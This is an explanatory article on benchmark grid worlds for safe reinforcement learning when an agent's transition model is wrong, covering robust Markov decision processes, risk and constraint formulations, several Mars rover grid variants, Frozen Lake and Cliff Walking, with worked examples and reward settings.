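# Benchmark environments for safe reinforcement learning under model misspecification

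## Markov decision processes, wrong models and safe behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The agent usually learns in a simulator, or from a limited record of past data, and then has to act somewhere else. If the simulator's probabilities are wrong, behaviour that was safe in training may be dangerous in use. Model misspecification is the usual name for a difference between the transition probabilities an agent trained or planned with and those it meets when tested. Researchers study this problem in benchmark environments, which are small artificial domains, usually grids, where a move can fail at random and the experimenter can change the failure rate between training and test. Most of the vocabulary comes from the theory of Markov decision processes, which grew out of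 operations research in the 1950s.

### A corridor with one bad cell

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task in which an agent acts repeatedly and the outcomes depend partly on chance. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s′) for that step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

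As an example, suppose a corridor has three cells, A, B and C. The agent starts in A, where it can stop or move to B. Stopping gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode (one run of the task). Moving to B always succeeds and gives no reward. B is the hazardous cell. Its only action is to move to C, and this move fails with probability p. The reward is 10 for success and −10 for failure, and the episode ends either way. The value of γ is 0.9.

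A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of odds over actions, to each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there onwards. From B this is 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p. Going on from A is therefore worth 0.9 times as much, 9 − 18p, and stopping is worth 2 whatever p is. The Bellman equation states the general rule for the best achievable value V:

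V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ], summing over s′

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward from its best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. For cell A the equation reduces to V(A) = max{2, 0.9 V(B)}. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves the standard results for finite problems, that the equation has exactly one solution and that a policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal from every starting state, without memory or randomisation. Value iteration finds the solution by starting with any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

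| Choice in cell A | Value if p = 0.1 | Value if p = 0.5 | Worst value for p from 0.1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Going on is the best choice when the failure probability p is below 7/18, about 0.39, and stopping is best when p is above it. An agent that planned with p = 0.1 but meets p = 0.5 will go on, fail half the time and average 0, when stopping would have earned 2. Its plan was optimal for its model, but the model had the wrong value of p.

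### Chance, ignorance and wrong rewards

An agent that knows p is 0.1 still cannot know whether the next crossing will fail. This uncertainty is aleatoric. It comes from randomness in the process itself, so more data will not remove it. An agent that does not know whether p is 0.1 or 0.5 also has epistemic uncertainty, which it could reduce by watching crossings. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a car. The same push on the accelerator gives a slightly different speed each time, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, that uncertainty is epistemic, because a better scale would narrow the range. A range for p in the corridor involves both kinds, because the agent does not know the exact probability of a random event.

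The agent's best choice depends on whether it has grounds for assigning probabilities to the values in that range. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, going on is worth the average of 7.2 and 0, which is 3.6, so the agent should go on. But Badings and colleagues argue that without information about how likely the different values are, treating the unknown quantity as random is unjustified. An agent without that information may prefer to base its decision on the worst value in the range, in which case it should stop.

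A wrong reward function causes a different problem. Suppose p really is 0.1, but the true penalty for a failure is 100 and the designer wrote 10. Going on is then worth −0.9, but the agent will still go on. Observing more crossings would not reveal the mistake, because they fail exactly as often as the agent's model predicts. Wrong transition probabilities do show up in the data, at least if the agent survives long enough to collect some.

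The two errors also affect the expected return differently. Grand-Clément writes this return as a sum, over states and actions, of the discounted number of visits to each pair times the average reward there. An error in the reward does not change the visits, so its effect on a fixed policy's return is linear. An error in the transition probabilities does change the visits, and these probabilities multiply over many steps. In a longer corridor with ten hazardous moves, the chance of getting through is about 35% when each move fails with probability 0.1 and about 11% when that probability is 0.2. This is one reason a modest error in a failure probability can ruin a long mission. The benchmarks in this field mostly hold the reward fixed and vary the transitions.

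### Planning against the worst model

The nominal model is the single transition model that an agent trains on or treats as its best estimate. A robust Markov decision process puts an uncertainty set beside it, a collection U of transition models that the agent wants to guard against, and looks for the policy π with the highest guaranteed return:

max over π of min over P in U of the expected return of π under P

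An agent that maximises this quantity is called robust. Researchers often describe the problem as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary adversary, "nature", then picks the most damaging model in the set. The idea dates from 1973, though most of the work on it came after 2005.

The set of possible models often comes from data. One can estimate each transition probability from a finite record of past transitions and put a margin around the estimate, wider where observations are few. Grand-Clément includes a result that the robust policy achieves at least its worst-case return with a probability no lower than the probability that the true model lies in the set. A wider set gives more confidence but a lower guaranteed return, and the guarantee does not hold if the true model lies outside the set.

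In the most convenient case the worst model comes from a small change to the Bellman equation, with a minimum inside the maximum:

V(s) = max over a of min over P(· | s, a) in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

For the corridor with p anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the inner minimum is at p = 0.5, so V(B) = 0 and V(A) = max{2, 0} = 2. The robust agent therefore stops. If the nominal model (p = 0.1) is right, stopping loses 7.2 − 2 = 5.2, a loss known as conservatism. If p is 0.5, stopping gains 2 over continuing. Whether stopping is worthwhile depends on how plausible one considers the higher values of p, which the robust formulation can express only through the choice of the set.

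The inner minimum takes slightly more work to compute when there are more than two outcomes. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the procedure for the case in which each probability has a lower and an upper limit. It starts every outcome at its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the outcomes from worst to best, filling each up to its upper limit until none is left. If a good outcome has a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and the only alternative has one between 0.2 and 0.4, the worst case gives the good outcome 0.6 rather than 0.5, because the alternative cannot exceed 0.4 and the two must add up to one.

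The equation above relies on rectangularity, the assumption that the worst-case transition probabilities can be chosen independently for each state, or for each state-action pair. Under this assumption, finding the worst model for a given policy is itself an MDP, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities in each state. Researchers first proved that state-by-state computation works when these choices are independent for every state-action pair, and later extended the proof to sets where they are independent only between states (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024, *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*). Under the weaker assumption, the best policy may have to randomise, and the value it guarantees can depend on whether the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing. In an example by Suilen and colleagues, the agent can guarantee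 75 if the adversary must choose before seeing the action, but only 55 if the adversary can choose afterwards.

Without rectangularity, even computing the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so in practice no known method copes with large instances. Grand-Clément shows this with a proof adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. In the proof, the agent earns a reward only in its starting state, so the worst case keeps it away from that state for as long as possible. The constraints link the states so that the longest possible absence exists only if the network has a tour through every state. Deciding whether such a tour exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

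Rectangularity is a convenient assumption, but it makes the agent pessimistic. Suppose that dust covers either cell A or cell B but never both, that leaving a dusty cell fails with probability 0.3, and that leaving a clean one always works. Going on is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 3.3 if the dust is on A and 3.6 if it is on B. The agent should therefore go on, since it can expect at least 3.3, while stopping is worth 2. A rectangular set cannot rule out dust on both cells, and in that case going on is worth −0.48, so the agent stops and takes the 2. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the same problem with a chess player who prepares for the worst reply in each position separately, although some of those replies could never occur in the same game. They also blame uncertainty sets that are too large because good ones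 are hard to build.

How much the rectangularity assumption matters depends on the domain. If one parameter sets the failure probability of every cell in a grid, the cells' probabilities can't vary independently, so the true set of models is not rectangular. But if failing is worse than carrying on in every cell, the worst model has the highest failure probability everywhere. That model belongs to the true set, so the rectangular calculation still gives the right answer. The calculation can be wrong when changing the parameter helps in one place and hurts in another. In an example of Grand-Clément's, a single parameter governs two states, and the worst value is high for one state and low for the other. Sideways slips can easily create the same conflict, because they may push the agent into a hole from one cell and towards the goal from another.

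Memoryless policies are a further source of pessimism, because a policy that only looks at the current state cannot use what the agent has learned about the model. Grand-Clément gives a small example with two possible models and two actions. One action always leads to a good state and the other always leads to a bad one, but the models differ in which action is which. The best memoryless policy chooses between the actions at random, with equal probability, at every step. A policy that chooses at random only once, observes the resulting state and then keeps taking the action that leads to the good state earns about 1.8 times as much at γ = 0.9 under either model. Uncertainty-aware agents, which estimate their own uncertainty and act on the estimate, try to obtain some of this gain.

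### Three meanings of "safe"

In the robust tradition, a safe agent is one with a good worst-case return over the uncertainty set. Other researchers call an agent safe if it has a thin tail of bad outcomes, a definition that applies even when the model is exactly right. In the corridor with p known to be 0.1, going on yields a discounted return of 9 in nine runs out of ten and −9 in the tenth. The average over the worst fifth of runs, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is 0, and an agent that maximises CVaR stops. The ordinary expected value of going on when p is 0.5 is also 0. The two values match because, as Grand-Clément notes, one can rewrite the risk-averse problem as a robust one for a broad family of risk measures. An agent that is averse to risk can therefore behave in the same way as one that guards against model error.

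The remaining meaning is a cap on failures. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a, s′) to the usual ingredients and keeps it apart from the reward:

maximise the expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

If each failure costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, the expected cost of a corridor episode is its failure probability, and d is the highest acceptable value. Let p be 0.3 and d be 0.2. Going on has an expected return of 3.6 but breaks the cap, while stopping returns 2. The best permitted policy goes on with probability two thirds, which gives a failure probability of exactly 0.2 and an expected return of about 3.07. Unlike in an ordinary MDP, the optimal policy may therefore have to randomise, and it may also depend on where the agent starts. A penalty inside the reward differs from a cap because a large enough reward at the goal can always outweigh it.

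These meanings can lead to different actions even in a simple case. If p is known to be 0.1 and the cap on the probability of failure is 0.2, the capped agent goes on, while the agent that judges actions by the worst fifth of outcomes stops. A cap by itself gives no protection against a wrong model. An agent that plans with p = 0.1 expects to fail in 10% of episodes, well below the cap, but if the true value of p is 0.5, it fails in 50%.

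### Why the domains are small

In a domain with a few hundred states or fewer, a computer can solve the Bellman equation to any desired accuracy for both the nominal model and the true one. The experimenter then knows the best possible return and can measure how far each agent falls short. In a large simulator with a neural network controller, a poor test result might come from the wrong model, too little training or bad luck in exploration, and these causes are hard to separate.

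In small domains, a single number can also describe the whole model error. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, used FrozenLake, an 8 by 8 grid with holes in the ice. The agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.4 and slipped to one side with probability 0.6. The planner's model was correct except next to holes, where it understated the slip probability by ρ. At ρ = 0.1, an ordinary planner had an average discounted return of 0.172 over 1,000 runs and a robust one 0.177, a difference well within the noise. At ρ = 0.6, where the model included no slipping next to holes, the returns were 0.080 and 0.118. The ordinary planner reached 0.249 with the true model.

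The robust planner did clearly better once the error was large, but it was given the value of ρ and the locations of the cells with a faulty model. Shazman and colleagues list the need to know ρ in advance as a limitation. The 0.249 is not the true optimum, because all of the planners looked only three steps ahead. The comparison therefore isolates the damage done by the wrong model but does not show how much return a full solution of the 64-cell grid would have added.

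Small grids have also been used to study other safety questions. AI Safety Gridworlds, for example, is a 2017 collection of tests for several kinds of unsafe behaviour. To study wrong transition models, researchers have rebuilt the Mars rover grid several times since 2015. Its training and test environments can differ in just one failure probability.

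## How stochastic failure is built into a grid world

The effect of a failure probability depends on what the designer of a grid decides a failed move does. A failed move may carry the agent into a neighbouring cell, leave it where it was or end the episode. The same probability can therefore lead to a small delay or an almost certain crash, and the agent may or may not be able to reduce the danger. This matters particularly for the Mars rover grid, because researchers have used that name for environments with quite different failure rules.

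### Failure rules in a single cell

Suppose an agent in the middle of a grid chooses to move east. The table below gives the probability of each outcome under seven rules. In the first two, δ is the probability that the environment ignores the agent's choice and draws one of the four directions at random. The slip probability is σ, the chance of a gust of wind is w, and the failure probability is p. In the last rule, θ is the success probability, which the agent does not know.

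| Rule | Agent reaches the cell to the east | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | 1 − 3δ/4 | north, west or south: δ/4 each |
| Random slip with a rock to the south | 1 − 3δ/4 | north or west: δ/4 each; episode ends: δ/4 |
| Sideways slip | 1 − σ | north or south: σ/2 each |
| Slip in place | 1 − σ | no movement: σ |
| Wind from the north | 1 − w | south: w |
| Direct failure | 1 − p | episode ends: p |
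| Unknown tile | θ | a bad state: 1 − θ |

Descriptions of the random slip are often ambiguous about whether the draw includes the direction the agent chose. If the draw covers all four directions, an agent that chooses east with δ = 0.05 goes east 96.25% of the time and in each other direction 1.25% of the time, so the slip probability is only 0.0375. If the draw leaves out the chosen direction, the slip probability is 0.05. The difference is small at δ = 0.05 but large when δ is close to 1. The table and the calculations below assume the draw covers all four directions.

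If there is a rock to the south, the agent's 1.25% chance of sliding south becomes a 1.25% chance of ending the episode, although the agent slips no more often than before. The risk per move is therefore zero in open ground, 1.25% next to one rock and 2.5% between two. When the agent is next to a rock, its choice of direction does not affect this risk unless it moves toward the rock, so it can only lower the risk by spending less time near rocks.

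Under the sideways rule, the choice of direction does matter. If there is a rock in the cell to the south, an agent that heads east or west will hit it with probability σ/2. An agent that heads north avoids this risk because it can only slip east or west. So even with the same map and slip probability, the slip rule can determine whether a careful agent can ever crash.

Wind pushes the agent in the same direction whatever move it chooses. In the table's version, a gust replaces the agent's move. In the best-known windy grid, from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, the wind instead adds an upward shift of one or two cells to every move in the middle columns, so an agent can partly cancel it by steering down. Unlike the other disturbances, wind can also help, because a gust towards the goal saves a move. If one wind speed applies to the whole grid, a rectangular uncertainty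 set may exaggerate the danger, because it allows strong wind beside the rocks and weak wind where wind would help. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the related example of a drone in uncertain wind. Planning only for the worst conditions may be too cautious there, because the wind does not depend on the drone's policy.

An agent that slips in place only loses time. At the other extreme, direct failure ends the episode after a single failed move, wherever the agent is standing, so keeping away from rocks doesn't protect it.

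The unknown tile's transition probabilities could have the same form as those of any other rule, but the agent doesn't know them and has to find them out or guard against the worst. Derman and colleagues used a small problem of this kind in 2019, with seven states and no map. The agent can take a sure reward of 0.14 or choose one of three other actions, which lead either to a gold state worth 1 or to a bad state worth nothing. The experimenters set the probability of reaching the gold state to 0.001, then 0.8, then 0.1, then 0.9. Without discounting, gambling is better when this probability is above 0.14, so the best action changed at every switch. An agent that knew the current probability could have chosen easily, so the only difficulty was noticing when it changed.

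### Four versions of the Mars rover

The oldest map in the family comes from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015). A robotic vehicle crosses a 64-by-53 grid of terrain from position (60, 50) to position (60, 2). Obstacles fill 80 cells, which leaves 3,312 states. The vehicle can move to any of its four neighbours, but with probability 0.05 it moves to a random neighbour instead, because of noise in its sensors and controls. Hitting an obstacle ends the mission. To test the effect of a wrong model, Chow and colleagues shifted about half of the obstacles by one cell and left the slip probability unchanged.

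Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) use the name "Mars rover" in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* for a domain they credit to Chow and colleagues. Their rover starts in a safe region at the top left and has to reach the top right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.95 and randomly otherwise, and crashing into a rock ends the episode. The designers placed the rocks so that the shorter route passes more of them. The rover's neural network takes the whole grid as input, and if it uses no padding, its layer sizes imply a grid of roughly 30 by 30 cells.

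Tessler and colleagues tested whether an agent could find the shortest route that keeps the probability of failure below a chosen cap. Their rover trained and was tested with the same slip probability, so this version involves no model misspecification. During training, the rover sometimes started from a random cell because it would otherwise have explored too little of the map. The probability of a random start fell as training went on, and tests always began at the top left.

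In 2019 Derman and colleagues used the same name for a grid world with a different failure rule. The grid is 10 by 10 cells, and the rover starts from a random cell in a zone at the top left and has to reach the bottom right corner. If it chooses a move towards the goal, the episode ends in failure with probability p, which was 0.005 in training. Otherwise it moves as intended. The rule doesn't involve rocks or sideways slips.

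The seven-state problem helps explain this rule, because Derman and colleagues introduced their grid as a larger version of it. A move towards the goal corresponds to one of the gambles, and a move in another direction to the safe action. They also cite the 2015 and 2018 maps as inspiration, but the way their rover fails comes from the seven-state problem. The experimenter can make the model wrong by changing p alone, which is convenient for studying misspecification. The 2019 grid no longer offers a choice between a short, dangerous route and a long, safe one.

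*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) makes the same choice. Its grid also has 10 by 10 cells, but it follows the 2018 design, in which rocks end the episode and the shorter path is riskier. The rover moves in its chosen direction with probability 1 − ε and randomly otherwise, so ε plays the same role as δ above. The experimenters trained the policies with ε = 0, then tested them at higher values.

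| Version | Map | Result of a failed move | Probability in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 64 by 53, with 80 obstacles | Random neighbour; an obstacle ends the mission | 0.05 |
| 2018 | Rocks, with more along the shorter route | Random direction; a rock ends the episode | 0.05 |
| 2019 | 10 by 10, from top left to bottom right | The episode ends at once | 0.005, only for moves towards the goal |
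| 2023 | 10 by 10, with rocks | Random direction; a rock ends the episode | 0 |

The 2018 and 2023 versions are nearly identical in description, but they test different things because the 2023 version sets the slip probability to zero during training. An agent that trains with a 5% chance of a random slip benefits from keeping away from rocks even if it optimizes only its average return. Without slips, it only has to avoid entering rock cells, so a route that passes next to ten rocks is as safe as any other. An ordinary agent in the 2023 version therefore learns nothing from its nominal model that would make it keep its distance from rocks. If it takes a safe route, it does so by luck or because its training method builds in some caution.

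If the random direction is drawn from all four, the rover's choices have no effect at ε = 1, and every policy has the same expected return. Differences in expected return between agents therefore shrink to zero as ε approaches 1, so two agents with similar scores there may not be equally robust. The informative part of the range is the middle, where slips are common enough to make a route beside the rocks risky but the agent still has some control.

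The phrase "tested on Mars rover" does not fully describe an experiment. It could refer to a known risk of slipping, a map with misplaced obstacles, an underestimated chance of sudden failure, or slips that never occurred in training. An agent that does well in one of these cases may have no advantage in another.

### Detours and refusals

To see how much the rule matters, suppose a rover has to make 18 moves, the minimum between opposite corners of a 10 by 10 grid, and the failure parameter is 0.05 in every case.

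With random slips and a row of rocks directly alongside the route, each move has a 1.25% chance of ending the episode, and the total risk is about 20%. If the rover keeps one free cell between itself and the rocks, it crashes only after slipping towards them twice. Provided it steps back after the first slip, the risk over the whole trip is about 0.3%. Moving to the safer lane and back adds at most two moves. On the 2019 grid, with p = 0.05, the risk is 60%.

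| Situation (parameter 0.05, 18 moves) | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Random slip, rocks directly alongside | about 20% |
| Random slip, one free cell before the rocks | about 0.3% |
| Direct failure on every move towards the goal | about 60% |

Taking a detour cannot improve the 2019 rover's chance of reaching the goal. From the top left corner, the rover needs at least 18 moves towards the goal, each with the same failure probability p. A move away from the goal is safe, but the rover then needs an extra move towards it. The best possible chance of arriving, for any agent however it was trained, is therefore (1 − p)^18. This is 91% at the training value of 0.005, 40% at 0.05 and 1.8% at 0.2.

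The rover can still decide whether to set out. With n moves left, its chance of arriving is (1 − p)^n, which rises as it gets closer to the goal. A rover that requires at least an even chance of arriving will set out from anywhere on the grid at p = 0.005, but only from within 13 moves of the goal at p = 0.05 and within three at p = 0.2. If it is farther away, it can move around safely until the episode reaches its step limit.

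An agent on a map with rocks has more options. It can take the short route, leave a margin of one cell, leave a wider margin or go around the rocks. The safer routes take longer, so these maps can show how cautious an agent is, while the 2019 grid mainly shows whether it will move at all. A robust agent that doesn't move on the 2019 grid may be making the right choice for the worst p in its uncertainty set. The same agent might still cross a field of rocks, where it has a better way to respond to the danger.

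In the lane with one free cell between it and the rocks, the risk grows roughly with the square of the slip rate, because a crash takes two slips. This lane is still a better choice than moving right beside the rocks. But if the true slip rate is eight times the rate in the agent's model, the agent will underestimate the risk per move in the lane by a factor of more than 60, compared with a factor of eight beside the rocks.

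The rules also differ in how safely an agent can learn about the danger. On a map with rocks, most slips take the agent to a free cell, so it can notice them and estimate the slip rate in open ground before it goes near a rock. In the 2019 grid, the first failure ends the episode. Until then, the agent's only evidence is its own survival, which is weak evidence because an agent survives 18 moves 91% of the time at p = 0.005 and still 40% of the time at p = 0.05. It could learn much more by remembering failures from earlier episodes, if it is allowed any. A grid where every informative event is fatal therefore gives uncertainty-aware agents little chance to demonstrate their abilities within a single episode.

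### Frozen Lake and Cliff Walking

Gymnasium, an open-source library of standard reinforcement learning environments, includes two older grids. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a sheet of ice with holes in it, and falling into a hole ends the episode. The library supplies 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 maps. Slipping is on by default. The agent moves in its intended direction with a success rate of one third, and the remaining probability is split equally between the two perpendicular directions. An agent that tries to move east therefore goes east, north or south with equal probability. Users can change the success rate or turn slipping off. The experiment by Shazman and colleagues described earlier used a success rate of 0.4.

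The default setting is extreme, since the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and slips sideways otherwise. If there is a hole to the south, an agent that heads east has a one in three chance of falling in, the same as if it headed south. An agent that heads north cannot fall into that hole, because it can only slip east or west.

As a result, the safest action can be to steer into a wall. On the 4 by 4 map, the second cell in the left-hand column has a hole to its right. An agent in that cell can avoid all risk by steering left into the outer wall. It then stays put, slips up or slips down with equal probability, and eventually a slip carries it past the hole. Only one cell on this map, with holes on both its left and its right, has no safe action. The agent cannot be sure of avoiding that cell on its way to the goal, so any policy that tries to reach the goal carries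 some risk.

Cliff Walking has 4 rows and 12 columns. The start is at the bottom left, the goal is at the bottom right, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. A fall sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode. Slipping is off by default, so the shortest route, 13 moves along the edge, is safe for an agent that follows its plan. Sutton and Barto used the grid to compare learning methods. In their version, the falls came from exploration, the random actions the learner took to learn about the environment. That danger disappears when exploration stops, so the default grid can't be used to test the effects of a wrong transition model unless the experimenter adds another disturbance.

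Gymnasium also has a slippery version of Cliff Walking, with the same equal split between the chosen direction and the two perpendicular ones. Every move along the edge has a one in three chance of ending in a fall. An agent can still cross without ever falling, though the slips slow it down a lot. It leaves the start by steering left into the wall until it slips upwards, and then travels one row above the edge. Whenever it slips down to the edge, it heads straight up, which can only move it up or sideways. Once it is in the last column, it can safely head down to the goal.

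The slippery cliff is therefore less dangerous than its slip probability of two thirds suggests. If the slips went in all four directions, as on the rover maps, every visit to the edge would carry some risk of a fall. Comparing results from Frozen Lake or Cliff Walking with results from a Mars rover grid therefore requires checking the direction of the slips as well as their frequency. The default settings matter too, because slipping is on in Frozen Lake and off in Cliff Walking unless the user changes it.

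### Grids from 2025

Abate and colleagues use a grid with obstacles, where the agent tries to reach a target in as few steps as possible. A slip leaves the agent where it is, and hitting an obstacle sends it back to the start. The agent has two actions for each of the four directions. One slips with a fixed probability p, and the other with a probability anywhere in an interval from q to p, where q is less than p. Every cell has the same structure, and the largest grid has 10,000 cells.

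The two kinds of action are equally good in the worst case, since both then slip with probability p. In every other case the action with the interval is better. An agent that considers only the worst case has no reason to prefer that action, even though it can never do worse by choosing it. Abate and colleagues built the grid to expose this kind of tie. A second version fixes the worst slip probability, for example at 0.25, and leaves the improvement on it unknown. The adversary chooses that improvement separately for each cell, but not for each action within a cell.

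A slip never moves the agent sideways, so the agent can hit an obstacle on the map only by heading for it. The slip probability affects only how long a route takes. If each attempt fails with probability 0.25, a step takes 4/3 attempts on average, and an 18-step route takes 24. A higher slip probability increases the average time for every route by the same proportion, so the shortest route around the obstacles remains the best one. The grid is therefore a clean test of how an agent chooses between two actions with different uncertainty, but it doesn't test whether the agent keeps a safe distance from obstacles.

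*List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a 5 by 5 grid with a failure rule much closer to that of the 2019 rover. The agent can only move right or up on its way to the opposite corner. Each move succeeds with a probability close to 0.5. Otherwise the agent enters an absorbing failure state, which it can never leave. In each cell one of the two directions is slightly more likely to succeed, and the better direction alternates between neighbouring cells in a chessboard pattern.

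Zhang and colleagues designed the grid to study replicability, meaning whether repeated training runs produce the same policy. Each cell has two nearly equal actions, so small errors in the estimated probabilities can change which one looks better. The agent must make eight successful moves, each with about a one in two chance, so it reaches the goal only about 1 time in 256. Alternating between right and up improves these odds because it always uses the better direction. In a simpler chain of states, they used success probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. With those values, the best route across the grid would succeed 0.53% of the time and the worst 0.28%.

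Taking the better route therefore nearly doubles the chance of success, but more than 99% of attempts still fail. Unlike the 2019 rover, this agent also has no safe move it can make instead of attempting the trip. Robust and ordinary agents must both keep taking risky moves until they fail or arrive, so this version of the grid cannot test whether an agent stops when continuing is too dangerous.

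## How rewards, failure penalties and episode limits are set

A grid with a safe alternative tests caution only if the rewards make that alternative worth taking. Whether an agent should cross, take a detour or stay put depends on four numbers the designer picks: the reward for reaching the goal, the penalty for failure, the penalty for each step, and the episode limit, which is the number of steps after which the experimenter ends the episode. The discount factor γ matters just as much, although Derman and colleagues list it with the learning algorithm's settings for their 2019 rover, not in the description of the grid.

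The best policy depends only on the ratios between the three rewards, so multiplying all of them by ten leaves it unchanged. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step can change it, because episodes differ in length, and a constant bonus favours longer episodes while a constant penalty favours shorter ones.

### Published settings

Two other grids are useful for comparison with the rovers. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) used 5 by 5 grids with one lava cell and one goal cell. All their maps follow the same transition rules, so the experiment tests agents on unfamiliar maps rather than under model misspecification, but the rewards are simple and fully stated. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues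 (2025) trained agents on a 4 by 6 grid without slips and tested them with slips. A dash in the table means the grid's description gives no number.

| Grid | Goal | Failure | Any other step | γ | Episode limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues, 2015 | 0 | −40 | −1 | 0.95 | – |
| Tessler and colleagues, 2018 | 0 | −0.6 at first, then learned | −0.01 | 0.99 | – |
| Derman and colleagues, 2019 | "high" | negative | small, negative | 0.9 | 200 |
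| Kenton and colleagues, 2019 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Derman and colleagues, 2023 | positive | negative, worse than a step | small, negative | – | – |
| Ma and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.99 | – |

The 2019 and 2023 rover papers give the rewards as symbols, such as R_success and R_fail, and state only their signs or order, not their numerical values, so readers cannot rebuild either grid from the text alone.

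*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) uses neither a discount nor a separate episode limit. Its method adds up the rewards along a recorded path of fixed length, then searches for the smallest number of actions that would have to change for the expected total to reach a chosen threshold. In one recorded run, the agent walked into a fire. With one changed action, most of the alternative paths avoided the fire but none reached the goal, and with two changes over 60% reached it. The threshold partly replaces the failure penalty used elsewhere, because it determines whether avoiding the fire is enough.

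The sign of the step reward determines whether ending an episode early lowers or raises the agent's return. Besides their 2023 rover, Derman and colleagues used Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 for every step in which the pole stays up. If the pole falls, the agent loses all the rewards it could still have earned, so Cartpole works without a failure penalty. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, the agent receives −1 for every step until it arrives. Most of the rover grids also give a negative reward at each step. A crash ends the episode and stops these negative rewards, so the failure penalty has to be large enough to keep the agent from crashing on purpose.

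The 2015 penalty is set to 2/(1 − γ), which is 40 at γ = 0.95. A vehicle that drives forever at a fuel cost of 1 per move accumulates a discounted cost of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 20. Crashing therefore costs twice as much as the longest possible drive. If the penalty were below about 18, the vehicle could lower its total cost by hitting an obstacle next to its starting point, since even the 48 moves of a direct route cost 18.3. Chow and colleagues explain the size of the penalty as a compromise between deterring collisions and limiting their planner's computation, which increases with the penalty.

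By the same measure, the 2018 rover starts with a weak crash penalty. It loses 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 by wandering forever, 0.6 by crashing, and around 0.25 by directly crossing a grid about 30 cells wide. Reaching the goal is best, but a rover that has not yet found the goal does better by hitting a rock than by continuing to search. The training algorithm can raise the crash penalty later. In the 2025 grid, the agent loses 10 by wandering forever and only 1 by hitting a block, but it gains nothing by hitting blocks because each hit sends it back to the start and the step penalties continue.

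Ma and colleagues also record a separate safety cost of 1 each time the agent hits a block or tries to leave the grid. In Frozen Lake, steering into the outer wall is the safest action in some cells, but in the 2025 grid every such attempt counts against the safety cap. To avoid this cost, an agent has to move back and forth between open cells.

### The break-even failure probability

Recall that the 2019 rover's chance of crossing its grid from corner to corner is at best (1 − p)^18, where p is the failure probability of each move towards the goal. Let arrival be worth G and failure −F, and suppose for now that waiting is free and that there is no discounting. Going is then worth

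(1 − p)^18 G − [1 − (1 − p)^18] F

The expected return from going is positive when (1 − p)^18 is greater than F/(F + G). With G = F = 1, as in the grid of Kenton and colleagues, the rover needs a better than even chance of reaching the goal, so p must be below 1 − 0.5^(1/18), or about 0.038.

| Failure penalty, if the goal is worth 1 | Chance of arriving that the rover needs | Going pays while p is below |
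|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.125 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.038 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.0053 |

The top row corresponds to Frozen Lake's default rewards, which are 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, including falling into a hole. With these rewards, an agent never gains by refusing to cross, however slippery the ice. It may still choose a safer route, because falling in ends its chance of reaching the goal.

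In the bottom row, the threshold is only just above the training probability of 0.005. If the failure penalty were more than about 10.6 times the goal reward, the rover should stay put even in its training environment. The 2019 paper gives these values only as symbols, which does not rule this out. The ratio was presumably lower, because the ordinary rover did well at p = 0.005 by heading for the goal. But without the numbers, readers cannot work out the test probability at which the best behaviour changes from going to staying, so they cannot tell whether a rover that stops at p = 0.05 is right to stop or too cautious.

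Because the threshold depends on the 18th root, it changes by a smaller factor than the penalty does. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 10, a factor of 100, lowers the threshold by a factor of about 24. The threshold also falls as the distance grows. When the reward and penalty are equal, the threshold is 0.018 in a 20 by 20 grid, where the corners are 38 moves apart, instead of 0.038.

### Adding a step cost and a limit

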